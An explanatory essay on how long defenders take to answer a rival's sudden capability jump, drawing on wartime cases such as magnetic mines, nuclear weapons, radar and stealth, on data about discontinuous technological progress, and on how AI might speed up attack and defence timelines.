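# Can Defences Keep Pace When a Rival's Capability Jumps?

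## The question and the time periods that decide it

In a war or an arms race, one side sometimes gains a capability much stronger than any it had before, and the other side then needs time to find an answer. Britain was in this position in the autumn of 1939. Germany had begun to lay mines that a passing ship's magnetic field could set off, but the British minesweepers in service could deal only with the older moored mines, which exploded when a ship struck them. In late November the Royal Navy recovered a magnetic mine from a mudflat and learned what fired it, which allowed Britain to design an effective sweep. Mines of all types sank 79 merchant ships in the first four months of the war, according to the chapter *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* in Stephen Roskill's official history of the naval war. The losses could have been much worse, but Germany had started the war with only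 about 1,500 magnetic mines, and Britain knew enough to defeat them before Germany could make many more.

A rival's capability jumps when it advances much further than it would have on the previous trend in the same time. Whenever this happens, the question is whether defenders can respond before the rival benefits. The wars and arms races of the twentieth century are good evidence about where delays come from, but they don't settle what will happen with artificial intelligence, which may change the speed of both attack and defence.

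### Four responses

A defender can counter the new capability, copy it, absorb its effects, or deter the rival from using it. Russia now builds its own version of the Shahed-136, a cheap Iranian one-way attack drone. Ukrainian manufacturers counter it with small, remotely piloted interceptor quadcopters, as FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm* describes. The United States copied the Shahed. An Arizona company reportedly reverse-engineered one that Ukrainian forces had recovered, and Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reported the American version's first use in combat, against Iran. A hospital that can restore its records from backups can absorb a ransomware attack, and Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, counts disaster recovery as an important part of cyber defence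 for this reason. The United States used deterrence during the Cold War, when it threatened nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

It matters whether a government is buying a countermeasure or a copy of the rival's weapon. A countermeasure is any device, tactic or policy that reduces what the rival gains from the new capability. A copy does not qualify, since owning LUCAS drones, which are modelled on the Shahed, does not bring down Shaheds. A copy may still help to deter the rival or restore a balance in some broader sense, but the people threatened by the original weapon are no safer on the day the copy enters service.

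Other lists of options are broader. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in the military magazine Al Jundi of Michael Horowitz's book of the same name, lists adoption, offsetting or countering, forming alliances, and shifting toward neutrality. Alliances and neutrality change a state's relations with its rivals without changing the weapon. They can be quicker than any engineering, though a state needs willing partners.

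### Response time, warning and exploitation time

Response time runs from the defender's first warning until a countermeasure is in use on a useful scale. The defender has to notice the threat, decide what to do, and develop, produce and deploy the countermeasure, and any of these stages can be the slowest. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, describes how organisations slow down or freeze when a surprise first reaches them, and only afterwards collect information and choose a course. A defender can also notice a threat and still decide badly. Germany tested metallic chaff, which fools radar with false echoes, before Britain used it in the Second World War, but cancelled its programme for fear that the British would find out.

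A defence can also fail at the last step, the response. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and reported it to ground control himself, so detection took no time. The Swiss Air Force still sent no escort, because it did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays and the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02.

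Militaries try to save time in the later stages. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports a $9 million contract for the company Machina to prove that it can build the drones with robots at remote locations. If that works, the drones would be built closer to the front and shipped a shorter distance.

The rival also faces delays. Exploitation time is how long it needs to turn a first working version into something it can use on a scale that matters. Germany, for example, had a small stock of magnetic mines in 1939 and laid only about 470 in the first three months of the war. Warning is the interval between the defender's first sign of the new capability and the rival's first working version. The National Academies compare such signs to a smoke alarm because they give people time to act before the full shock arrives.

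From these three quantities follows a simple rule for the exposed period, the time during which the rival can use the new capability and the defender has no adequate answer:

exposed period = response time − warning − exploitation time (or zero, if the result is negative)

The rule is a bookkeeping aid, not an established model. It subtracts the date on which the rival can use its capability at scale from the date on which the defender has an answer in place. It resembles an older idea in computer security, "time-based security", which Winn Schwartau proposed in 1999 and Farhang and Grossklags later used as the basis for a game-theoretic model. In this approach, protection time is how long an attacker needs to carry out an attack, detection time is how long the defender takes to discover it, and reaction time is how long the defender takes to restore a safe state. Schwartau considers a system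 safe if protection time exceeds the sum of detection and reaction time.

### A worked example

Suppose that a defender needs 36 months to respond, gets 6 months of warning, and faces a rival with an exploitation time of 12 months. (The numbers are invented.) The first warning comes in month 0. The rival has a working version in month 6 and can use it at scale in month 18. The answer is ready in month 36, which leaves 18 exposed months. Changing one term at a time gives the following, in months:

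| Change | Response time | Warning | Exploitation time | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Warning comes six months earlier | 36 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Warning comes six months after the first working version | 36 | −6 | 12 | 30 |
| Defender responds a third faster | 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Rival exploits four times faster | 36 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Defender obstructs the rival's production | 36 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

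A month gained in any of these time periods helps the defender equally. A defender that cannot speed up its factories may still be able to gain time by watching the rival more closely or hindering its production. These options are easy to overlook because responding faster tends to get most of the attention.

The negative warning in the table occurs in computer security, where victims often learn of an attack long after it has succeeded. Among 150 malware and hacking incidents with exact figures, Farhang and Grossklags found an average of 198 days between the intrusion and its discovery. Only five incidents in their data gave an exact time for the theft of information, which took between two days and two months. Five cases are very little evidence, and an intrusion into one company is a much smaller thing than a rival's new weapon, but the average time to discovery was far longer than any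 of these thefts took.

Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. If the first sign had come ten years sooner but been ignored for those ten years, warning would have risen from 6 months to 126 and response time from 36 months to 156, but the exposed period would still have been 18 months. Britain made better use of its time before the war. It had made magnetic mines itself in the First World War, and in July 1939 the Navy tried a clumsy magnetic sweep, which worked reasonably well against British mines. But Britain lacked the German firing mechanism when war came.

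The terms also affect one another. A defender with little warning may rush, and the National Academies point out that rushing countermeasures makes mistakes more likely. A shorter warning can therefore lengthen the response time if the first countermeasure fails and the work has to start over. The rival may also change its device or tactic to restore what the countermeasure took away (a counter-countermeasure), and then a new exposed period can begin.

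### Why partial protection matters

Protection arrives gradually, but the rule treats a defender as exposed until the day the answer arrives and as safe from then on. In computer security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accounted for this gradual change by plotting the danger from a software flaw against time. He defined the area under that curve as the "window of exposure" (Schneier 2001, in *Crypto-Gram*). Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and it rises by orders of magnitude once someone writes a tool that lets unskilled attackers use it. It falls when the developer issues a fix, but never to zero, because many people don't install the fix.

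In the worked example, suppose the rival inflicts one unit of damage in each of the 18 exposed months, for a total of 18. If the defender introduces a stopgap in month 24 that halves the damage, it suffers 6 units before the stopgap and 6 more in the twelve months after it, for a total of 12. The exposed period is still 18 months, but the total damage is the same as if the defender had instead finished the full answer six months early.

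Stopgaps can be crude. On 21 November 1939, before the Navy had a magnetic mine to examine, Britain put out the coastal lights in the Thames estuary and stopped traffic there at night, because the lights had been helping German vessels place their mines accurately. This brought immediate relief to the approaches to London. In January 1940, according to the Australian War Memorial, a specially fitted Wellington bomber exploded a magnetic mine on its first sortie. These aircraft could sweep only a narrow path, which nobody could mark, and the Navy stopped using them in home waters once it had something better.

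How much protection is "adequate" is therefore a judgement, and two careful people could put the end of the same exposed period months apart.

### Cheap is not the same as fast

Much of the literature on attack and defence concerns cost. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given spending by an attacker. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in its defence. The balance is then 3:1, so the defender spends about 33 cents to offset each dollar of attack. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann) likewise compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's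 deployed forces. Lohn lists other uses of the phrase, including the extent of the damage and the inconvenience of defending, and doubts that a single definition is feasible.

Even when measured by cost, the balance may vary with how much each side spends. Lynn-Jones's ratio implies that $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason why it should be. A wall along a whole border, for example, is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the shorter wall. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that companies must spend the money on defence, which many may not do.

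*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is more pessimistic about spending. In its model of AI investment in cybersecurity, the attacker gains both from stronger attacks and from degrading existing defences. The attacker gains more from degrading defences when there are more of them, so a defender's initial advantage can erode as its own investment grows. Both results come from stylised models, and which one fits a given case depends on whether attackers can turn a defender's systems against it.

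None of these definitions includes a time period. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missile costs between $4 million and $7 million, by FlightGlobal's figures, and manufacturers deliver only about 600 a year. A LUCAS drone costs at most $55,000, and one Russian factory makes as many as 5,500 Shahed-type drones a month. Shooting down drones with Patriots is very expensive, but a country that already owns Patriots can do it from the first night of an attack. Interceptor quadcopters cost less, but Ukraine endured years of bombardment before it had them in quantity. A defence can therefore do well on cost but be slow to field or produce. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article on military AI from the US Army War College's press, accordingly treats cost per effect, the average time to field a new version and the pace of production as separate measures.

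### What AI could change

AI may shorten the attacker's periods, the defender's, or both. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* gives an example of each. Two Israeli researchers, Nahman Khayet and Efi Weiss, built a proof of concept that turns newly published information about software flaws into working attack tools at almost no cost, cutting exploitation time to minutes. In a US Air Force exercise, AI helped commanders by sorting quickly through data, which shortens the time needed to notice and decide.

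It is hard to tell which side gains more speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) argues that many tactics on both sides are already fast and may not get much faster. It also offers defenders some reassurance, since they can deliberately slow things down by requiring a human to approve risky actions, throttling data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

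The worked example shows why equal speed-ups need not cancel out. The defender's 36-month response consists of 6 months for noticing and deciding, 12 for developing, 10 for producing and 8 for deploying. If AI makes development four times faster, that stage takes 3 months and the whole response takes 27. Suppose AI also makes the rival's exploitation four times faster, cutting it from 12 months to 3. The exposed period is then the 27-month response minus 6 months of warning and 3 months of exploitation, which leaves 18 months, the same as before. If the rival's research speeds up too, and warning shrinks from 6 months to 2, the exposed period grows to 22 months. But if AI could make every stage of the response four times faster, the response would take 9 months, and the exposed period would be only 4 months even with the shorter warning.

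So much depends on the stages that AI does not affect. These probably include the work of factories, installation crews and government. RAND's *Taking the Measure of AI and National Security* (2023) predicts that policy will almost always lag behind the state of technology. A rival that operated entirely through software would have few such stages, and some people fear that its lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all other actors.

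## What counts as a sudden jump in capability

Judging whether a capability has jumped requires an estimate of how far the old trend would have taken it. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, made such estimates for dozens of technologies. The group wanted to know how often past progress had been abrupt, as a starting point for judging how likely abrupt progress is in AI. Grace (2020) summarised the findings in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

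### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump (a "discontinuity", in its vocabulary) as the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ previous progress per year) − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump as the number of years the advance would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. In its invented example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. By this measure, a field that stagnates for a century and then makes up the lost ground in one step has not jumped.

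The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty, and looked for data on each one they took up. Grace's summary covers 37 trends, though the project's main page, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), counts 38. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Five more clearly put one between 10 and 100 years ahead, including the iron-hulled British warship HMS Warrior in 1860 and the Fairey Delta 2, a jet that set an airspeed record in 1956. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too sparse or erratic for that guess to be very reliable. A researcher judged each case individually, and AI Impacts calls the clear ones "robust".

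The ten events in the top group are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a superconducting ceramic, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, and the first intercontinental ballistic missile.

### The nuclear calculation

Explosives show how much the assumed shape of the trend can affect whether a gain counts as a sudden jump. An explosive's power for its weight is usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of the explosive. By Grace's figures, this rose fourfold over roughly a thousand years, from about 0.5 to about 2. For Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, it was about 4,500, or 2,250 times the earlier best.

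Explosives had become four times as powerful over a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. At that pace, a 2,250-fold gain, or about 11.1 doublings, would have taken around 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also assumes an exponential trend, but uses slightly different starting figures and arrives at about 7,000 years. If the trend were linear instead, at 1.5 units per thousand years, the next 4,498 units would have taken about 3 million years.

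Nuclear weapons are a jump on any of these assumptions. In milder cases, whether there was a jump can depend on the assumption. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, applied the same kind of calculation to the time it takes to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was about one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress.

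Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump also depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons greatly increased explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that the energy of one ton of TNT cost about $10,400 when bought as TNT and $16,800 when produced by building another Fat Man-type bomb (both in 2014 dollars). Spreading the cost of the whole wartime project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price comes from a 1920 appropriations bill and excludes the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, these figures don't suggest a large saving. The change for the military was that one aircraft could now deliver the equivalent of some 20,000 tons of TNT.

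### Why some technologies jump

Nuclear weapons drew on a new physical principle. They release energy from the atomic nucleus, while chemical explosives release it by rearranging atoms. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points to a large gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear sources. The best chemical store of energy in her table, hydrogen, holds 142 megajoules per kilogram, and the weakest nuclear one, tritium, holds about 584,000. Even a poor nuclear weapon was therefore likely to release far more energy per kilogram than the best chemical one.

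However, a new principle does not always produce a jump. Jet-propelled cars could eventually go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first jet cars to beat them were only a little faster. The land speed record did begin to rise more quickly, from 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet propulsion to 164 miles per hour each year soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle.

Grace explains the difference by a threshold. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from each split atom go on to split others, and below a certain "critical mass" of material the reaction dies out. Engineers therefore could not start with a weak bomb and improve it year by year. A commenter on Grace's post objected that very small nuclear weapons do exist, such as the American Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett is much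 closer to other nuclear weapons in power per kilogram, the measure that jumped. AI Impacts' own case study attributes the jump to the energy gap, not the chain reaction. The gap probably explains most of the jump, since even a bomb that fizzles can release far more energy than the same weight of TNT.

Concentrated investment also mattered, mainly for the timing. Physicists mostly began to think nuclear weapons were plausible around 1939, and the United States then spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs. Grace argues that a tiny budget spread over centuries would also have produced nothing for a long time and then a powerful bomb. But a slow project would have given rivals decades to notice it. In fact, a rival that understood the danger at the earliest reasonable moment had about six years of warning.

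Another sort of threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Aircraft became faster for sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because no aircraft could fly far enough. Those gains reached the record all at once in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed without stopping at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts this at 351 years of progress.

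The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern in a more extreme form. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its speed at the start determines how far it goes. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest possible range is

range = v² ÷ g

where v is the launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the speed quadruples the range. A missile launched at about 3,270 knots comes down within 300 kilometres, and Grace estimates that crossing even the narrowest part of the Atlantic takes a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. A slow intercontinental ballistic missile is therefore impossible. When the Soviet R-7 made its first successful test flight in August 1957, the speed at which a weapon could cross the ocean rose from 288 knots to something like 10,000, or about 500 years of earlier progress. By Grace's rough calculation, the journey from Moscow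 to New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. (The 14 hours assumes the speed of a 1945 propeller airliner. The jet bombers of the mid-1950s were faster, but the missile was still roughly twenty times as fast as they were.)

Jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but the nuclear case fits it. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. A defender who prepares for the first version of a new weapon may soon face a far better one.

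### A jump in a metric, usable power and surprise

A record can jump without adding much military power, and a jump in either may not surprise a careful observer. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918, set an altitude record but mattered little in battle. Its shells climbed to 42.3 kilometres. The previous record in AI Impacts' data was about 17 kilometres, from a German naval gun of 1914 known as "Max". AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts the difference as 227 years of progress.

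The gun was a poor weapon because it fired a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. The gun's origins are consistent with that. Porter (2021) recounts in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the arms maker Krupp proposed it in late 1916, that the army gave the company no more than 14 months to get the design ready for production, and that Krupp based it on surplus naval guns to save time. The altitude record may have jumped because the army wanted something different, without a comparable leap in what its engineers could do.

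The R-7 was a much more important weapon, but its usable power also lagged behind the record. The website New Space Economy reports that crews needed up to 20 hours to prepare one for launch, and that the huge launch sites were impossible to hide from American spy planes. An unprepared R-7 could have taken longer to hit New York than an aircraft ready to take off. These weaknesses made it a poor basis for a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union declared it operational in 1959, about two years after the test, and soon replaced it with better missiles. Under the exposed-period rule, the 1957 test ended the warning period and started the exploitation time.

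The missile did not have to come as a surprise either. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and German V-2 rockets climbed to 85 kilometres in 1942 and about 175 kilometres in 1944. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have used the range formula to work out roughly how fast the first intercontinental missile would have to be, though not when it would arrive. Someone who followed bomber speeds, the obvious measure, would have had no warning. The nuclear bomb was harder to foresee because no trend in explosives pointed to it. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible a few years before their first use.

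A weapon that involves no jump in capability can also catch a defender unprepared. Magnetic mines did this to Britain in 1939, even though Britain had once made such mines itself.

Military strength is very hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) concludes that these rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, probably did not bring a jump in rate of fire, because other guns of the time fired about as quickly. AI Impacts does not know whether they brought a jump in military strength, which is what an opposing army would have cared about.

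### Weaknesses of the evidence

The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, shows several of the problems at once. By weight or by tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. By length, Sempere found, it was only about 40 years ahead. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a substitute. And even the 400 years assumes that ships were growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds that a hyperbola fits the warships well. On that curve growth keeps accelerating until, in about 1869, ships become infinitely large, and the Great Eastern is only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola obviously failed soon afterwards, and about forty years went by before anyone built a larger ship. But a forecaster in 1857 could not have known that, and the curve fitted the past. (The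 ship itself lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable.)

The Paris Gun result is almost as sensitive to the choice of trend line. AI Impacts calculated that the gun was 227 years early by drawing a straight line from a balloon flight in 1783 to the naval gun of 1914. An exponential curve through the same two points makes it only about 60 years early, which would remove it from the top group. The data are also inconsistent, since Grace's summary gives the earlier altitude record as around one mile, while the project's own data give 17 kilometres. Grace expects many small errors of this kind, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three of the robust events.

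About a third of the trends contained at least one robust jump of more than a century. That share is not a base rate, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain such a jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that progress on the things people care about is mostly smooth. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance much more abruptly, Christiano compared AI to computers, aircraft, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, and objected that Yudkowsky was treating it like nuclear weapons. AI Impacts suggests that Christiano might be right because people search hard for improvements on measures they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. Its data give some support to this view. The sixteen trends that tracked a secondary feature of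 a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each (counting the unclear ones), against 0.7 for the other trends. Even in a sample chosen for its jumps, robust jumps of over a century's progress accounted for only about 14% of all progress.

In a reply discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky argues that history looks smooth in hindsight, once one knows which measure to plot. The intercontinental missile partly supports him, since the smooth trend was in rockets but the trend that mattered to air defences was in bombers. People also disagree about how common big jumps have been. A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, another instalment of the debate, surveyed a list of technologies and found big jumps much more common than the 5% the participants kept mentioning. However, the commenter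 counted any "plausible" jump and marked one example, the printing press, as probably wrong.

Christiano's view seems the better guide to technology in general, but it is less reassuring for defenders than one might expect. The cost of explosives, which is what most buyers care about, may not have jumped at all, but that would not have helped a city under attack.

AI Impacts' cut-offs are also more useful for studying history than for planning a defence. They exclude jumps of less than ten years' progress, but a rival that arrives three years early can put a defender in serious trouble if the defender planned on the old trend and needs 36 months to respond. Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides large advances in fields that already move quickly. If a capability doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a thousandfold improvement in one step, and a hundred-year jump requires a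 factor of about 10³⁰. Modern technologies may therefore produce few jumps by this measure and still change faster than anyone can respond.

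## How long technical leads have lasted

A technical lead ends when the rival copies the new capability or finds a way to offset it. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) estimated that three twentieth-century leads lasted from nine months to nearly twenty years. Brow, a US Air Force officer, wrote the study when the Pentagon was planning to spend billions of dollars on a new technological edge over China and Russia.

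| Lead | Holder | Main rival | Brow's dates | What ended it, according to Brow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain | Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany built an effective warning system of its own |
| Atomic weapons | United States | Soviet Union | 1945 to 1949 | The first Soviet test |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | At first the Soviet Union, later everyone | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Chinese and Russian defences that keep US forces at a distance |

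Brow looked for the causes in four variables. The first is political context, which covers the rivals' relations with each other and what they feared. The second is a country's scientific and industrial base. The third is security, meaning how well the holder kept its secrets. The fourth is "systemic integration", or how well the holder combined the technology with its other forces and with a plan for using them.

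### Radar: better science, worse system

Germany had stronger radar science than Britain. Heinrich Hertz discovered in the 1880s that radio waves bounce off objects, and another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a device for detecting ships in 1904. By 1938 Germany had a radar called Freya, which worked at shorter wavelengths than Britain's Chain Home stations and was more accurate.

Britain wanted radar to warn of bombing raids. German aircraft had bombed London in the First World War, and the government expected them to come back. Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, joined the radar stations to a control network that told fighter squadrons where to go. With warning of a raid, he could leave fighters on the ground until the bombers were on their way, instead of keeping aircraft in the air around the clock. German radars also passed reports to fighters, but each unit depended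 on its own sets and nobody directed the system as a whole. All the radar equipment that Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about £10 million, roughly the price of one battleship.

Germany's technical strength made British radar harder for the Germans to recognise. Wolfgang Martini, the German air force's head of signals, learned of British transmissions at a wavelength of about 12 metres but did not believe they came from a radar, because German sets had used far shorter wavelengths for years. When the main bombing campaign opened in July 1940, the German air force's intelligence survey of British air power did not mention radar.

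The nine-month figure is uncertain. Brow assigns the nine months to the Battle of Britain, though the main bombing began only in mid-July. Germany also had little reason to build a national warning network while it was on the attack, and it built one after Allied bombers started to arrive in large numbers. The figure may therefore reflect when Germany needed such a network more than how long it took to build.

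Evidence from outside Brow's three cases also supports the importance of integration. *Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026) distinguishes the advantage of a better machine from that of a better system. In 1940 the French army was more mechanised than the German one, and much of its equipment was as good or better. But German units had mobile radios, which let tanks, aircraft and artillery work together faster than French commanders could respond. This integration enabled Germany to defeat France, but a lack of integration led to its defeat by Britain a few months later.

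### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, much less than some American officials had expected.

Espionage shortened the American lead in building the atomic bomb. By January 1945, the Soviet Union had at least two spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied detailed specifications. Soviet scientists had known about plutonium, the explosive material in the Nagasaki bomb, since early 1943. Brow thinks they would have succeeded without spies, but somewhat later. In September 1945, scientists at Los Alamos had similarly declared that the bomb rested on no new fundamental principles and that other countries could probably build one within a few years. By then, the United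 States could also no longer keep secret that such a bomb worked.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but could not dominate the Soviet Union, mainly because it had few bombs and limited means of delivering them. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100 bombs, most with a yield of around 20 kilotons. Its bombers were slow, and it is unclear how many would have got past Soviet fighters. The Soviet Union also kept a huge army in Europe. Large-scale bomb production came only around 1950, so under the exposed-period rule, exploitation time took up most of the lead.

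Politics mattered too. Some senior officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb, but the Truman administration rejected the idea. It is hard to know whether a government with a thousand bombs would have decided differently. The monopoly brought some smaller benefits. Brow credits it with giving the United States the confidence to resist Soviet pressure over Berlin in 1948 and letting the country send many soldiers home.

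Brow dates the end of the American advantage to the first Soviet test, arguing that each side could then respond in kind. This is too early, because one successful test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal. It needed its own exploitation time to build one, and even longer to develop a secure second-strike capability. In 1960 it still had only 354 strategic warheads, against 3,127 American ones.

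Brow's figure of nine months for the hydrogen bomb, from the American test in November 1952 to the Soviet test in August 1953, has the same problem. The 1953 Soviet device had a different design and a small fraction of the American yield. The Soviet Union did not test a more powerful two-stage bomb until November 1955, which makes the gap three years.

### Stealth and the rival that disappeared

Stealth aircraft are hard to see on radar because they send very little of its signal back. The strength of the echo depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, and the distance at which a radar can detect it follows a fourth-root rule:

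detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^¼

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the detection range by only about 16%. Shortening the range by 90% requires a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Most aircraft designers of the early 1970s concluded that the effort was not worthwhile. In 1974, engineers at the US company Lockheed began designing an aircraft made of flat, angled panels and calculating its reflections by computer. They drew on work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which US intelligence had translated in 1971. As with radar, the lead went to a different country from the one that did the early science.

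The US government then hid the project's existence. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer, explained that secrecy also kept rivals from learning that somebody had solved the problem. The Air Force revealed its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, in November 1988. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s flew 2% of the attack sorties and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets. This was due to their precision-guided bombs as well as their stealth.

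Brow's end date of 2002 is weak. In that year an American think tank published its first public papers on "anti-access" strategies, which aim to keep US forces out of a region, and a publication date says little about what those defences could do. Other choices give very different results:

- A Serbian missile shot down an F-117 in March 1999, although the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days.
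- China flew its J-20 stealth fighter in public in 2011, and Government Executive's *As China Shows Off J-20 Stealth Fighter, A Bit of Context* (2016) quoted a forecast that such aircraft could enter service as early as 2018.
- No rival had fielded a stealth bomber by June 2025, when an opinion article, Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), counted 27 years in which the American B-2 had gone unmatched.

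According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China's counter-stealth sensors are either unproven or seriously limited, for example by poor accuracy. But its air defences are formidable because they work together. The stealth lead lasted about fifteen years or has not ended yet, depending on how its end is judged.

The stealth case has a bigger problem. The United States developed these aircraft to get through Soviet air defences, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 before the two met in combat. Brow concedes that the advantage over the Soviet Union is speculative. A lead lasts a long time when no capable rival is trying to end it, and the aircraft went on to fight much weaker opponents. Iraq in 1990 had about one-twelfth of the American score on the index of national capability that Brow uses.

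Even weak opponents learned, though. Tollast and Watling observe that Western air power was decisive against Iraq in 1991 but much less effective against Serbia later in the decade, with similar technology on both sides. The Serbs were better trained, had seen what the aircraft could do, and used simple but competent measures to limit the damage. Using an advantage therefore weakens it, even if the enemy invents nothing.

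### What three cases can support

Brow ranks integration and an unstable political environment as the two most important variables. Both were present for radar and stealth, yet radar produced the shortest lead and stealth the longest. The two variables may help explain who gains an advantage, but they cannot explain how long it lasts.

The index of national capability is also a poor guide to which country holds a technical lead. It averages a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. Britain scored 0.094 in 1940 against Germany's 0.171, and the United States scored 0.12 to 0.13 in the 1980s against 0.16 to 0.17 for the Soviet Union. In both cases the country with the lower score held the technical lead.

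With four variables and three cases, almost any pattern could be a coincidence. The cases also use different tests for when a lead ended: a working system, a first explosion and a change in strategy. Brow concludes that how long a lead lasts depends chiefly on how capable the rival is, which is probably right but not much use to a planner.

### Is it cheap to catch up?

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that copying is easier than inventing. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote of the "advantage of backwardness". A latecomer can use the leader's research, avoid the leader's mistakes and spend the savings on a better version. In 1905, for example, Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. An article in China-US Focus predicts that China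 will likewise produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities by imitating American designs, but adds that a latecomer can still fail.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, reply that weapons have become too complex for this. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Every part can interfere with others, so the potential problems multiply faster than the parts. (Among 300 parts there are about 45,000 pairs, and among 300,000 parts about 45 billion, though most of these never interact.)

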